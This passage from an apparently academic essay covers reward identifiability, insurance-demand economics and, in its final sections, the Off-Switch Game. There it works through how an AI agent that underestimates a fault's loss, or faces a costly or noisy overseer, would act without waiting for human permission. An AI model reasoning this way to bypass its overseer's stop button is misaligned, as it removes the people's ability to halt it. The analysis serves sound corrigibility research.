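Response times also provide information about preference strength, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that they add information mainly when preferences are strong, where people choose the same option so consistently that their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, a method that ranked comparisons by response time needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the standard model. But response times also depend on how fast someone reads and how complicated the question is. Relying on them to distinguish a bad outcome from a catastrophic one would be rash, because people may reject both immediately.

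### What behaviour leaves open

The same difficulty appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where rewards are often not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind would not fix their values. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from the fact that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function behind it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other data, including comparisons between whole sequences of actions, and works out which differences between reward functions each kind of data cannot resolve.

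An unidentified reward can be harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants the best behaviour needs only a reward function that produces it. Suppose a robot learns when to press a stop button by watching people. It will press the button at the same moments whether it assumes the penalty for a fault is 50 units or 50,000. But if the owner asks it whether next year's machine should have a stop button, the two assumptions give opposite answers, and the data on when people pressed the button can't show which is right.

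The agent's beliefs raise a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour leaves uncertain about its beliefs about how the world works, and what this implies for predicting its actions when circumstances change.

More varied behaviour can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and his co-authors prove that if people act with some randomness, observers can recover their rewards, up to a constant, by watching them pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments. Watching people who are still learning a task can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) notes that expert demonstrations alone cannot show the intention to avoid danger, and infers rewards from agents that are still learning. A learner driver who brakes too late and then brakes earlier on the next lap shows a concern about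 danger that an expert's perfect lap may hide. This evidence is limited for severe dangers, because nobody wants learners to make fatal mistakes.

Methods that try to infer what people must avoid, instead of a full reward function, also leave the size of the danger undetermined. In the analysis of *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an algorithm can mark an action as forbidden by giving it any cost greater than that of the expert's own action. That is enough to keep a robot away from the action, but not to decide how much to spend on a guard rail.

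### The cliff experiment

Hanslope and Aitchison tested this problem in 2023 using a small gridworld with a cliff. A gridworld is a standard toy problem in which an agent moves from square to square and collects rewards or penalties. They first applied maximum-entropy IRL to 10,000 complete runs. This method, which extends the noisy choice model to whole sequences of moves, located the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling off it.

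The underestimate is informative because the data were plentiful. Saturation is a more likely explanation than deliberate shrinkage. Once the cliff is bad enough that players avoid it, making it worse changes their moves very little. The fit is then almost flat over a wide range of cliff penalties, and an algorithm that starts from small values may stop before it reaches the large ones. Their method does allow for shrinkage through an L1 penalty, which pulls all rewards towards zero with the same force whatever their size, but they set its strength to zero in the simulated run.

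Letting players give up reward for extra care produced signals of carefulness that partly solved the problem. Suppose extra care on one square lowers the chance of falling by 1 in 100. If a player gives up 1 unit of reward for that care, avoiding a fall must be worth at least 100 units to her. If she gives up 20 units, it must be worth at least 2,000. The amount players give up therefore continues to rise with the stakes after their choice of route has stopped changing.

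Paying for care is like buying insurance, so an observer can learn from the payment without seeing a fall. The method also has the same weaknesses as evidence from insurance purchases, since a player who does not know about the cliff, or who thinks care makes no difference, will pay nothing.

The evidence for it is thin. In the human part of the study, one of the two researchers played 10 runs, knowing the experiment's purpose. The board was small, the downside of taking care was clear, and players had few options. In a real workplace, people may slow down because they are tired or because the supervisor is watching, and an observer would have to separate those reasons from fear of an accident. The study shows that the failure can occur and that a signal of care can correct it in principle, but it doesn't show how large the failure is in systems that people use.

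There seems to have been no larger test of the method since. Hanslope's doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, *Catastrophic events in robotics and climate* (2026), presents the carefulness method alongside work on weather data and tropical cyclones. In the closest later work, *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025), Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues used a different approach to teach a robot which objects to keep apart. Their only demonstrations were seven short videos of a person moving objects safely around other objects. Because these covered very few situations, the researchers took a prior from ChatGPT, which rated about 60,000 pairs of objects from unsafe to safe.

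The combination worked well in 16 tabletop experiments. Fourteen people rated the robot's movements, and 196 of the 224 ratings for the new method fell in the best two categories. Movements by a human operator received 191 such ratings, and two learned policies received 31 and 29. A prior from outside the demonstrations supplied knowledge of dangers that the demonstrations never showed, and the estimates improved. But Chen and colleagues describe their risk scores as relative, with no absolute physical meaning. The scores are enough to rank a cup of water as riskier above a laptop than on an empty shelf, but not to work out whether a waterproof cover is worth buying.

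### Uncertainty and bias

A Bayesian would object that most of this is uncertainty rather than bias. If an analyst's prior matches how weights are really distributed, her average estimates will be too low for unusually important features and too high for unimportant ones, and the errors will cancel out. Where she has no data, she will correctly report a wide range. She should expect her estimates for protective options to be too low only if she knows that these options tend to matter more than other features, in which case she should give them a different prior.

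This objection is correct as far as it goes, and it rules out any general law that rarely used options must look worthless. It also shows that the prior in the earlier example was too narrow. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a weight above 5 a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. An analyst who adopts it for the stop is almost certain that the stop matters little, rather than ignorant of its weight, and one comparison will not persuade her otherwise. With a variance of 100, a single win would leave her with a range from about 0 to 20, which includes the true value and shows how little she knows.

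However, when the data cannot identify a quantity, two analysts who start with different priors may still disagree after any number of observations. A sound prior therefore needs other evidence about the danger, such as accident records from similar machines or an engineer's analysis of what a fault would do. An analyst under pressure for an answer may not look for this evidence and then, through several common habits, treat an unknown value as a low one.

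Regularising towards zero penalises large weights so that a model does not fit accidents in its data. A penalty on squared weights has the same effect as the normal prior in the table. This is sensible for thousands of features that probably don't matter, but it shrinks the weight on a rarely tested safeguard in the same way. Methods that infer constraints often favour simplicity too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates how different forbidden regions can explain the same expert's route, and describes choosing the smallest set of forbidden actions that accounts for it. That set leaves out any danger that never lay on the expert's shortest path, because avoiding it required no detour.

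Reporting only the middle estimate of a loss can also hide the value of protection. Suppose an analyst thinks a fault is equally likely to cause a loss of 5, 500 or 50,000 units, and one run in 10,000 has a fault. Using the middle value of 500, the stop is worth 0.05 units a run, a tenth of what it costs. Using the average of 16,835, it is worth about 1.7 units a run, more than three times its cost. The average is the right figure for an owner who cares about average gains and losses, and it depends almost entirely on the worst case.

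The most severe habit is to omit the feature from the model. This has the same effect as a prior that puts all its probability on a weight of zero, which no amount of data can change. The omission can even make the feature's estimated value negative. If a model of the machine includes output per run but has no term for what a stop prevents, the stop's only effect in the model is to reduce output. Its estimated value is then −0.5 units a run, whether the log covers 1,000 runs or a million.

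## Whether weak demand for protection shows that people value it little

People's decisions about whether to hold protection provide evidence that a record of its use cannot. But these decisions depend on how likely people think the danger is as well as how much it would hurt them. An observer who doesn't know what people believe may conclude from their refusal to pay that they don't mind the harm, when they only think it won't happen.

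### Different reasons for the same refusal

Suppose three factory owners have machines that develop a fault once in 10,000 runs, and each can buy a stop button for 0.5 units a run. The optimistic owner would lose 50,000 units in a fault but thinks faults occur only once in 200,000 runs. The owner with a spare machine knows the true rate and would lose only 2,500 units in a fault. The anxious owner would also lose 2,500 units but thinks faults occur once in 1,000 runs.

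| Owner | Believed fault rate | Loss from a fault | Value of the stop per run | Choice at 0.5 | Value at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 in 200,000 | 50,000 | 0.25 | Declines | 5 |
| Has a spare machine | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.25 | Declines | 0.25 |
| Anxious | 1 in 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 | Buys | 0.25 |

Each owner will pay up to the believed chance of a fault multiplied by the loss. The optimistic owner and the owner with a spare would therefore make the same choice at any price. If an engineer told all three the true fault rate, the optimistic owner would buy the stop, the anxious owner would give hers up, and the owner with a spare would still not buy one.

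An observer who assumes that everyone knows the true rate will infer from the optimistic owner's refusal that a fault costs him less than 5,000 units, when it costs him 50,000. The observer will also infer from the anxious owner's purchase that a fault costs her at least 5,000, when it costs her 2,500.

Economists study a version of this problem as state-dependent utility, in which the value of money or anything else to a person can depend on what has happened to her. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her choices among bets. His derivation assumes that a prize is worth the same to her in every state, which is often false in emergencies. Suppose a homeowner refuses to pay $15 for a policy that would give her $1,000 after a flood. If a dollar is worth the same to her with or without a flood, she must think a flood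 is less than 1.5% likely. But if she would move in with her daughter after a flood and have only half as much use for the money, she might think a flood is almost 3% likely and still refuse.

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for a solution in cases where people can influence which state occurs. If the homeowner knows how much clearing a drain lowers the chance of a flood, the amount she will pay to clear it shows how much she wants to avoid one, just as payments for extra care did in the cliff experiment. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also using people's preferences under stipulated probabilities as evidence. If someone asked the factory owners whether they would pay 0.5 units supposing that one run in 10,000 had a fault, the optimistic owner would say yes and the owner with a spare would say no. The weakness of this method is that it relies on what people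 say they would choose.

Real insurance records contain the same ambiguity. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that had each chosen two car insurance deductibles and one home insurance deductible. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. For 3,629 of the households, a single degree of risk aversion could explain all three choices if the household was allowed to act as if its chances of a claim differed from the researchers' estimates. For nearly half of these households, the explanation required such distorted chances, and households generally gave small chances much more weight than they should have.

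A household may act this way because it overestimates its chance of a claim, or because it knows the chance but gives small risks extra weight. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart if households at higher risk also believed their risk was higher. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because a letter stating the true claim rate might change the mind of a misinformed household but not of one that gives small risks extra weight.

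### Refusing flood insurance at a bargain price

The US government underwrites almost all of the country's flood insurance. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, linked over 70 million of these policies to records of houses and claims in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states between 2001 and 2017. In high-risk flood zones, the average premium was about two-thirds of the expected payout, yet more than 40% of homeowners had no policy.

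At such prices, even someone indifferent to risk should buy. If a policy costs $600 a year and pays out $900 a year on average, the buyer gains $300 a year on average, before counting any peace of mind. Reforms that Congress passed in 2012 and 2014 raised premiums every year for houses built before the rules on minimum elevation. Wagner tracked how many owners of these houses kept their insurance as the price rose, and estimated that only about half of high-risk homeowners would pay as much as their own expected payout.

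If these homeowners knew their risk, their refusals would imply that they like taking risks with their houses. Wagner thinks many of them underestimate the chance of a flood, as earlier studies also found. She finds that several other explanations, including a lack of cash and the hope of a public bailout, seem to play smaller roles. Her case rests partly on ruling out these alternatives, because data on premiums and purchases don't show what homeowners believed. But homeowners respond to some differences in risk. At the same price, the rules that require new houses to stand above a certain height reduce demand for insurance by 25% and insurers' costs by 31%.

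People who do buy insurance may not have thought about how much they need. On December 30, 2021, the Marshall Fire burned through suburbs between Denver and Boulder, Colorado. Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder (2024), in *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, examined the contracts of 4,859 affected policyholders and estimated that 74% did not have enough cover to rebuild and that 36% had cover for less than three-quarters of the cost.

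The best predictor of a household's shortfall was which of 24 insurers it had chosen, even after the researchers allowed for differences between policyholders. Insurers suggest a coverage limit when they quote a price, and buyers seem to have mistaken policies with less cover for cheaper ones. Many could have had more cover for the same premium elsewhere. Among households that lost their homes, each additional 10 percentage points of underinsurance lowered the chance of applying to rebuild within a year by 4 points, which makes it unlikely that they had planned to pay the difference from savings. The coverage limits in these buyers' contracts are therefore weak evidence of what full protection was worth to them.

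Weak demand can also be sensible if people already have some protection. In lecture slides titled *Asymmetric Information* (2025), the economist Amy Finkelstein notes that low-income adults in Massachusetts would pay far less for health insurance than their expected medical costs, and that hospitals there provide a lot of care that patients never pay for. If a hospital would write off three-quarters of someone's bills, insurance saves her only the remaining quarter, and she may refuse it however much she values being treated. Similarly, a factory owner who cares about faults might still decline to buy a stop button for a machine that already has an automatic cut-off.

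### How uneventful experience changes choices

Homeowners who have never had a flood may come to think that floods don't happen to them. Psychologists have compared people who read the odds with people who learn them from experience. As *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) recounts, Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who choose from experience act as if rare events were less likely than they are. People who read the odds tend to make the opposite error.

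In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, participants could draw from two options as often as they liked before making one choice for real money, and they typically stopped after about 15 draws in total. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 1 in 10 chance of a bad result has a 48% chance of never seeing it. A later meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) confirmed the difference between the two groups and found that it was larger when one option had a certain outcome, as paying a fixed price to remove a risk does.

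Long experience doesn't necessarily correct the error. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example of a physician who has seen many patients but relies on the few recent cases she remembers best. Those cases are unlikely to include a rare harm, so she will take more risks than she otherwise would. But small samples are not the whole explanation. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports that people choose differently when they learn the odds from a description than when they learn them from experience, even when the outcomes are equally likely.

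Disasters are also memorable, which makes people less likely to neglect them. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment that varied both the rarity and the size of outcomes. People neglected a rare outcome less when it was also the most extreme one, but rarity still had considerably more influence than size. Such experiments use small stakes, so they can't show how someone would weigh the loss of a house.

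An observer could also infer quite different values for protection from the same person's choices, depending on how recently something went wrong. In repeated choices, people's sensitivity to a rare event falls just after it happens and usually reaches its lowest point three trials later. It then rises to a peak after about 12 to 15 trials, as if they thought the event was becoming due again.

*Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* suggests that believing "it won't happen to me" may explain why most Western countries make drivers buy insurance and why safety at work must be enforced. Compulsory car insurance is weak evidence for this because it also protects the people whom drivers injure, and a driver could reasonably prefer not to pay for their protection.

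Experiments can remove this kind of doubt by fixing the stakes. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) studied why people are reluctant to take safety measures that are worth their cost. Participants ran a simulated system for 20 periods of 10 trials each and lost 100 points if security failed. They could remove the risk by updating the system, in one version for a fixed price of 10 points. Since everyone would lose the same number of points in a failure, participants who refused to update could not have done so because they had less to lose.

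Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) found a similar reluctance outside the laboratory, among owners of car radios with a detachable front panel. The radio is useless to a thief if the driver takes the panel with her. Buyers had chosen radios with this feature, but they were much more likely to detach the panel in the first two weeks than after a year. Removing it took some trouble and usually brought no visible benefit, because nobody would have broken into the car that day anyway. An observer who saw only how often drivers removed the panel in the second year would think they cared little about theft, although their choice of radio suggested they cared a good deal. To tell which decision better reflected the true risk, the observer would need to know how often thieves stole radios.

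### Paying too much for protection

People also buy protection that costs far more than it returns. In the economist Justin Sydnor's 2010 study of home insurance, the highest available deductible was $1,000, and more than 80% of households chose a lower one. Lower deductibles are often poor value. Suppose a household pays an extra $100 a year to reduce its deductible from $1,000 to $500, and has a 4% chance of making a claim each year. It gets back an average of $20 a year.

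Economists usually explain such purchases by risk aversion, but the level needed to explain these choices is hard to believe. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 103,000 American flood policies. More than 94% of the households chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles, and 77% bought enough cover to replace the whole house. In the standard model, the deductible choices implied a median relative risk aversion of 108, whereas economists commonly find values around 1 to 3 from other decisions. Someone with $100,000 and a risk aversion of 108 would refuse a coin toss that could lose her $1,000, however much she could win.

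Risk aversion this strong should show up in other decisions, but an earlier draft of the study found that it did not carry over even to the rest of the same contract. That draft, *Risk Preference Inconsistencies across Low and High Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016), reported that the preferences implied by a household's deductible would lead it to buy no flood cover at all. The household's choice of coverage limit, made at the same time for the same house, implied quite different preferences.

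The revised version's results are less clear-cut. One method gave a median risk aversion of at least 112 for the coverage limit, close to the figure for the deductible. Another gave about 3 but did not account for why so many households bought full cover. A model in which households exaggerate small chances fitted both choices much better. Even so, a typical household with a 1.33% chance of a flood in a year still acted as if the chance were 10% when choosing a deductible and 3.3% when choosing a coverage limit. Using deductible choices to estimate how much a household fears losing its home would overstate that fear.

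These results seem to contradict Wagner's, since both studies used data from the same federal programme. Part of the explanation is that Collier and colleagues looked only at households that had bought insurance, and the homeowners who most underestimate floods are unlikely to be among them. The studies' findings also differ on whether the insurance cost less than its expected payout. In Collier and colleagues' sample, 97% of households paid more than their expected payout. Their main sample left out areas exposed to storm surge, and their claims data ended in 2009, whereas Wagner's covered coastal states up to 2017. A few severe hurricanes can greatly change the average payout, so economists must estimate how often rare disasters happen before they can judge whether homeowners have the risk right.

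Financial economists have argued over a similar case since the 1980s. Shares have historically earned much more than safe government debt. Consumption varies so little from year to year that investors would have to be extraordinarily risk-averse to demand such a large premium. In 1988, Thomas Rietz proposed that investors fear an economic disaster that is absent from the usual data. Robert Barro developed the idea in 2006, using the economic collapses many countries suffered in twentieth-century wars and depressions.

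A simplified version of Barro's model shows how much difference the omission makes. In years without a disaster, the premium is approximately:

premium ≈ γσ² + p·b·(1 − b)^(−γ)

Here γ is relative risk aversion, σ is the ordinary variation in consumption, p is the yearly chance of a disaster, and b is the fraction of consumption and of share values that it destroys. Suppose γ is 3, σ is 2%, and each year has a 1% chance of a disaster that halves both consumption and share prices. The first term is 0.12 percentage points and the second is 4, so investors require about 4.1 percentage points in total.

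An analyst who leaves out disasters will greatly overestimate how cautious investors are in general and miss the particular danger that worries them. She has only the first term to work with, so she must raise γ to about 103 to account for the premium. She would then predict that investors would give up about 2% of their consumption to eliminate its ordinary fluctuations, when they would actually give up 0.06%. She would also place no value on protection against disaster, because her model doesn't include disasters.

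This explanation is difficult to test. When Rietz published it, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who had first described the puzzle, objected that the disasters he needed were too extreme. p and b concern events that may never appear in the data, so an economist can find values to fit almost any premium. Barro's international record makes the explanation more plausible, but it can't show what investors in a particular country believed.

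### Whether to take the choices at face value

Even if people buy too little protection in some cases and too much in others, some economists object to replacing their choices with an expert's calculation. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that standard economics identifies a person's welfare with what she would choose, and does not try to discover whether her choices make her happy. There is also a practical reason to defer to people who refuse insurance. They may know that they plan to move, that a relative would take them in, or that the insurer is slow to pay, none of which appears in an economist's data.

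Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, reply that treating every purchase as proof of a benefit, and every refusal as proof of none, implies that no insurance decision can leave anyone worse off. They tested this in a laboratory by estimating each participant's attitude to risk from one task, then offering the same person a series of insurance policies with known odds. They compared each policy's price with what it should have been worth to that participant, and found that people often gave up expected benefits by making the wrong decision. The proportion of people who bought a policy, which many trials of insurance in developing countries use to judge success, was a misleading guide even to whether the policy did them good.

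Because the participants knew the odds, mistaken beliefs about the risk cannot explain these results. But Harrison and Ng still relied on choices, using decisions in one task to overrule decisions in another. Someone who takes choices at face value can ask why the first task should have priority, especially as other researchers have found that the same households are more cautious about home insurance than about car insurance. If attitudes to risk vary with the situation, some apparent errors may instead reflect that variation.

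The argument for overruling a choice is stronger when the person would change it after learning a fact. The optimistic factory owner would buy a stop if he knew the fault rate, so giving him one would be consistent with his own values. The owner with a spare machine would refuse one even if he knew the rate. Telling homeowners their flood risk and then offering them a policy would give both sides better evidence than the refusals alone, though people who have gone decades without a flood may not believe what they are told.

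The answer affects policy. Taken at face value, Wagner's estimates imply that the government should raise flood premiums to the level of expected payouts, because many homeowners value their policies at less than they cost. If homeowners are underestimating the risk, the same increase does harm by leading more of them to go without insurance. Under some simplifying assumptions, requiring everyone in high-risk zones to buy insurance could then be worth billions of dollars a year.

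Demand can understate the value of protection even when nobody makes a mistake. Before they know whose house will burn, the households in Zeckhauser's town would together pay more than the fire engine's rent. But if everyone learned on New Year's Day which house would burn that year, only its owner would still pay for the engine, and not enough to cover the rent. An economist who measured demand the next day would advise the town not to rent the engine.

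*Measuring Ex Ante Welfare in Insurance Markets* (Hendren 2021) shows how to correct for this. In its example, people with a relative risk aversion of 3 have $30 each and will lose between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. Before learning anything about their losses, each would pay $5.50 for full insurance, which costs the insurer $5 on average. If they learn their exact losses first, each will pay at most the amount of their loss, so average willingness to pay falls to $5 and insurance seems to create no benefit. No insurer could stay in business, because at any price only people whose losses exceed it would buy. People are worse off than if they had all bought insurance before learning their losses, but the demand curve no longer reflects this.

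The missing benefit comes from moving money to people who turn out to need it. Insuring more people means lowering the price for buyers and charging those who don't buy to make up the difference. Hendren shows that, before learning their risks, people would pay an extra amount for a small expansion of this kind:

extra value = s(1 − s) · (−D′(s)) · m

Here s is the share of people with insurance, and −D′(s) is how steeply the price must fall to attract more of them. Together these terms give the size of the transfer. The last term, m, is how much more a dollar is worth to the insured than to the uninsured, as a proportion of its average worth. When half the people in the example have insurance, the insured have each paid $5 and the uninsured lose $2.50 on average, so a dollar is worth about 30% more to the insured. The price must fall by $10 to go from no one being insured to everyone being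 insured, so the extra value is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.3, or $0.75. The extra value varies with the share insured and averages $0.50 over the whole market, which is exactly the amount that late demand leaves out.

Hendren applied the method to subsidised health insurance for people in Massachusetts with incomes near 150% of the poverty line. Judged by observed demand, the best premium was $1,581, at which 41% would buy. From the point of view of people who did not yet know their health risks, it was $1,117, at which 54% would buy. Requiring everyone to have insurance would do $45 of harm per person judged by observed demand, but people who did not yet know their risks would have paid $169 each for the requirement. The $169 figure stays positive as long as relative risk aversion is above about 1.7, which is modest by the standards of this literature.

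Hendren's method assumes that people judge their own risks correctly. It can recover the value of insuring against news that has already arrived, such as a diagnosis, but it doesn't correct for the optimistic owner's underestimate of the risk. An analyst studying a real market may need both corrections. Correcting for early news raises the estimated value of insurance whenever a dollar is worth more to buyers than to non-buyers. Correcting for mistaken beliefs raises the estimate if people underestimate the danger and lowers it if they overestimate it.

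## What an agent can learn from a stop button that is seldom pressed

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses its own actions. An agent that learns from the factory's log is in much the same position as an analyst who reads it, except that the agent may be what the button stops. If the agent can decide whether to wait for the overseer's permission, or can disconnect her button, its estimate of the button's value helps determine whether she can use it.

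### What silence reveals

When people switch off a robot in a panic, they reveal something about what they want. Jeon and colleagues would like the robot to infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward, so that it avoids the same disaster next time without help. They call this "off" feedback, and note that earlier work had not spelled out how to learn a reward from such a sparse signal. Their method compares two courses of events, one in which the robot finishes and one in which it stands still once the overseer presses the button. In the noisy choice model, the probability that she stays silent is:

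P(silence) = exp(β·r(finish)) / (exp(β·r(finish)) + exp(β·r(stop)))

The more an overseer prefers finishing the task to stopping it, the less likely she is to press the button. An agent that sees no press therefore shifts probability towards reward functions in which finishing is better than stopping. Each run without a press counts as mild approval of what the agent did, and many such runs add up to strong approval.

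If the reward of a run is the sum of the rewards at each step, the steps before the press contribute the same amount whether or not the overseer presses, so they cancel out. A press is then evidence about what would have come next, not about what the robot had already done. This works only if the overseer could foresee what would have come next. A nervous overseer may stop a robot that was about to turn away from the edge of a table, and the robot would wrongly infer that she dislikes turning away.

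If no fault has occurred, an agent can't learn directly from an unpressed stop button how bad a fault would be. Suppose its reward function has one weight for finishing a run and another for a fault. In a run without a fault, the fault weight affects neither the value of stopping nor the value of continuing, so the agent's estimate of it stays at its prior value, whether the log covers 8,760 such runs or a million. The estimate can change only indirectly, if the model links runs with and without faults. For example, a network that scores runs by temperature may learn from warm runs the overseer didn't stop that heat is harmless, and apply this to a temperature at which the motor would catch fire. The agent would then lower its estimate of the harm from a fire, though the overseer has never seen one.

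Nor does the comparison put a value on the button. Suppose that having it costs k units a run. The overseer bears this cost whether or not she presses, so it reduces the reward of both courses of events:

exp(β·(r(finish) − k)) / (exp(β·(r(finish) − k)) + exp(β·(r(stop) − k)))

The factor exp(−β·k) appears in every term, so it cancels and leaves the original formula. Any benefit that does not depend on pressing, such as peace of mind, cancels in the same way. The agent could learn k only by seeing the overseer choose between a machine with the button and one without it.

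A stop button may also go unpressed because nobody was watching. Suppose that an overseer, when she is watching, leaves the button unpressed in 99% of good runs and 1% of bad ones. If she watches every run, the button is 99 times as likely to go unpressed in a good run as in a bad one. If she watches only a tenth of runs, it goes unpressed in 99.9% of good runs and 90.1% of bad ones, because she never sees the other nine-tenths. It is then only about 1.1 times as likely to go unpressed in a good run as in a bad one, so an unpressed button is little evidence that the run was good.

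An agent that mistakes the second overseer for the first would treat ten silent runs of the same kind as overwhelming evidence that she approves, when they favour approval by less than 3 to 1. It would need about 45 such runs to reach the 99 to 1 that a single silent run provides with the attentive overseer, and even that assumes the second overseer's attention varies independently from run to run. If she is always away at night, her silence at night is no evidence of whether she approves, however many nights pass.

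An agent could learn more from an unpressed stop button if it had a record of when the overseer was watching, or if it asked her to confirm that a run was good. Jeon and colleagues suggest that an agent could choose the kind of feedback it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, after accounting for the effort required of the person. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most useful at first and comparisons later. The agent can also learn from which kind of feedback the overseer chooses. If she could have corrected the robot's movement but switched it off instead, she probably thought that a correction would not be enough. By the same reasoning, an attentive overseer's silence is stronger evidence of approval when she had several easy ways to object.

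### The Off-Switch Game

An agent that cannot learn the button's value from the log can still calculate it from its beliefs about what the button prevents. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of this calculation. An agent is considering an action that is worth U to the overseer, and switching off is worth 0. The overseer knows U. The agent wants whatever is best for her, but has only a probability distribution for U. It moves first and can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can press the button or let the action go ahead.

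| Agent's move | Result if the overseer presses | Result if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | U | U |
| Proposes the action and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the paper is mainly uncertain about what the human wants, whereas an agent in the factory might know exactly what the overseer wants but be unable to detect a fault that she can see. The arithmetic is the same because in both cases the human knows U and the agent does not.

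A perfect overseer lets the action go ahead exactly when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U over the good cases, with every bad case replaced by 0. Δ is the amount by which waiting beats the better of the agent's other two moves, and it measures the agent's incentive to defer:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0)}

The first quantity is the average gain from good cases, and the second is the average loss from bad cases. If the action is bad on average, the gain is smaller. The agent would otherwise switch itself off, so waiting lets it keep the good cases. If the action is good on average, the loss is smaller. The agent would otherwise act, so waiting lets it avoid the bad cases.

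Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with a perfect overseer, Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The fire-engine town gained from its wiring survey for the same reason.

In the machine example, an ordinary run is worth 1 unit and a run with an unstopped fault is worth −49,999. The average gain from ordinary runs is 0.9999 × 1, or about 1 unit, and the average loss from unstopped faults is 0.0001 × 49,999, or about 5 units. Δ is the smaller figure, about 1. Running the machine without asking would lose 4 units a run on average, so the agent's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off.

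This calculation does not depend on how often the button has been pressed, so an agent can have a strong incentive to defer to an overseer who has never pressed it, as long as the agent has roughly the right beliefs about how often faults occur and how bad they are. The game is a counterexample to any claim that an agent must place a low value on a button that nobody uses.

An agent that gets those beliefs from reward learning can badly underestimate a severe loss. Suppose it has learned that a fault costs 1,000 units instead of 50,000. The average loss from faults is then 0.1 units a run, so Δ falls from 1 to 0.1. Running the machine without asking now appears to earn 0.9 units a run.

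Δ depends on the loss multiplied by its probability, so an agent that knew the true loss but thought faults happened once in 500,000 runs would get the same 0.1. An agent that concluded from a fault-free log that the fault rate was zero would have no incentive to defer.

If the overseer is perfect and waiting has no downside, the agent that has learned a loss of 1,000 still defers, because the expected benefit of deferring, 0.1, is more than zero. In that case, a fiftyfold error in the loss doesn't change what the agent does.

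### When waiting has a price

Waiting usually has drawbacks, because the overseer has to read the proposal, the machine stands idle while she does, and she sometimes makes mistakes. The next table shows how these drawbacks affect two agents, one that has learned the true loss and one that has learned a loss of 1,000. Each figure is the average value per run that the agent expects.

| Option | Learned loss of 50,000 | Learned loss of 1,000 |
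|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | −4 | 0.90 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a perfect overseer, at no cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Waits for a perfect overseer, at a cost of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Waits for an overseer with β = 2, at no cost | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Waits for an overseer who watches a tenth of the time, at no cost | −3.5 | 0.91 |

When waiting reduces the payoff by 0.5 units, the agent with the true loss still waits, since its alternatives are worth 0 and −4. The agent with the learned loss expects 0.50 from waiting and 0.90 from acting, so it acts without waiting. It actually loses 4 units a run, which is 4.5 units worse than if it had waited. It would make this mistake with any learned loss below about 5,000.

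The overseer in the row for β = 2 lets an ordinary run go ahead with probability σ(2), or about 88%, and stops the rest by mistake. She practically never misses a fault, because faults are so bad. The agent with the wrong loss expects about 0.88 from deferring to her and 0.90 from acting, so it acts alone. It would do so with any learned loss below about 1,200. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the amount of noise in the overseer's decisions, which is the inverse of the usage here, so this overseer would have a β of 0.5 in their paper.

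"The Off-Switch Game" illustrates the problem of a fallible overseer with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing her a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows well enough what it should do and she does not. An agent that is certain of U, the utility of its action, gains nothing by waiting for even a perfect overseer, and has something to lose if the overseer may get it wrong. The agent that has learned a loss of 1,000 reasons about an adult engineer much as the car reasons about the toddler.

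To study the balance between uncertainty and error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². They prove that:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the overseer lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how quickly this probability rises as U increases, and C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because her decisions depend on whether the action is good. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The incentive to defer therefore grows with the agent's uncertainty and shrinks as the overseer becomes more erratic.

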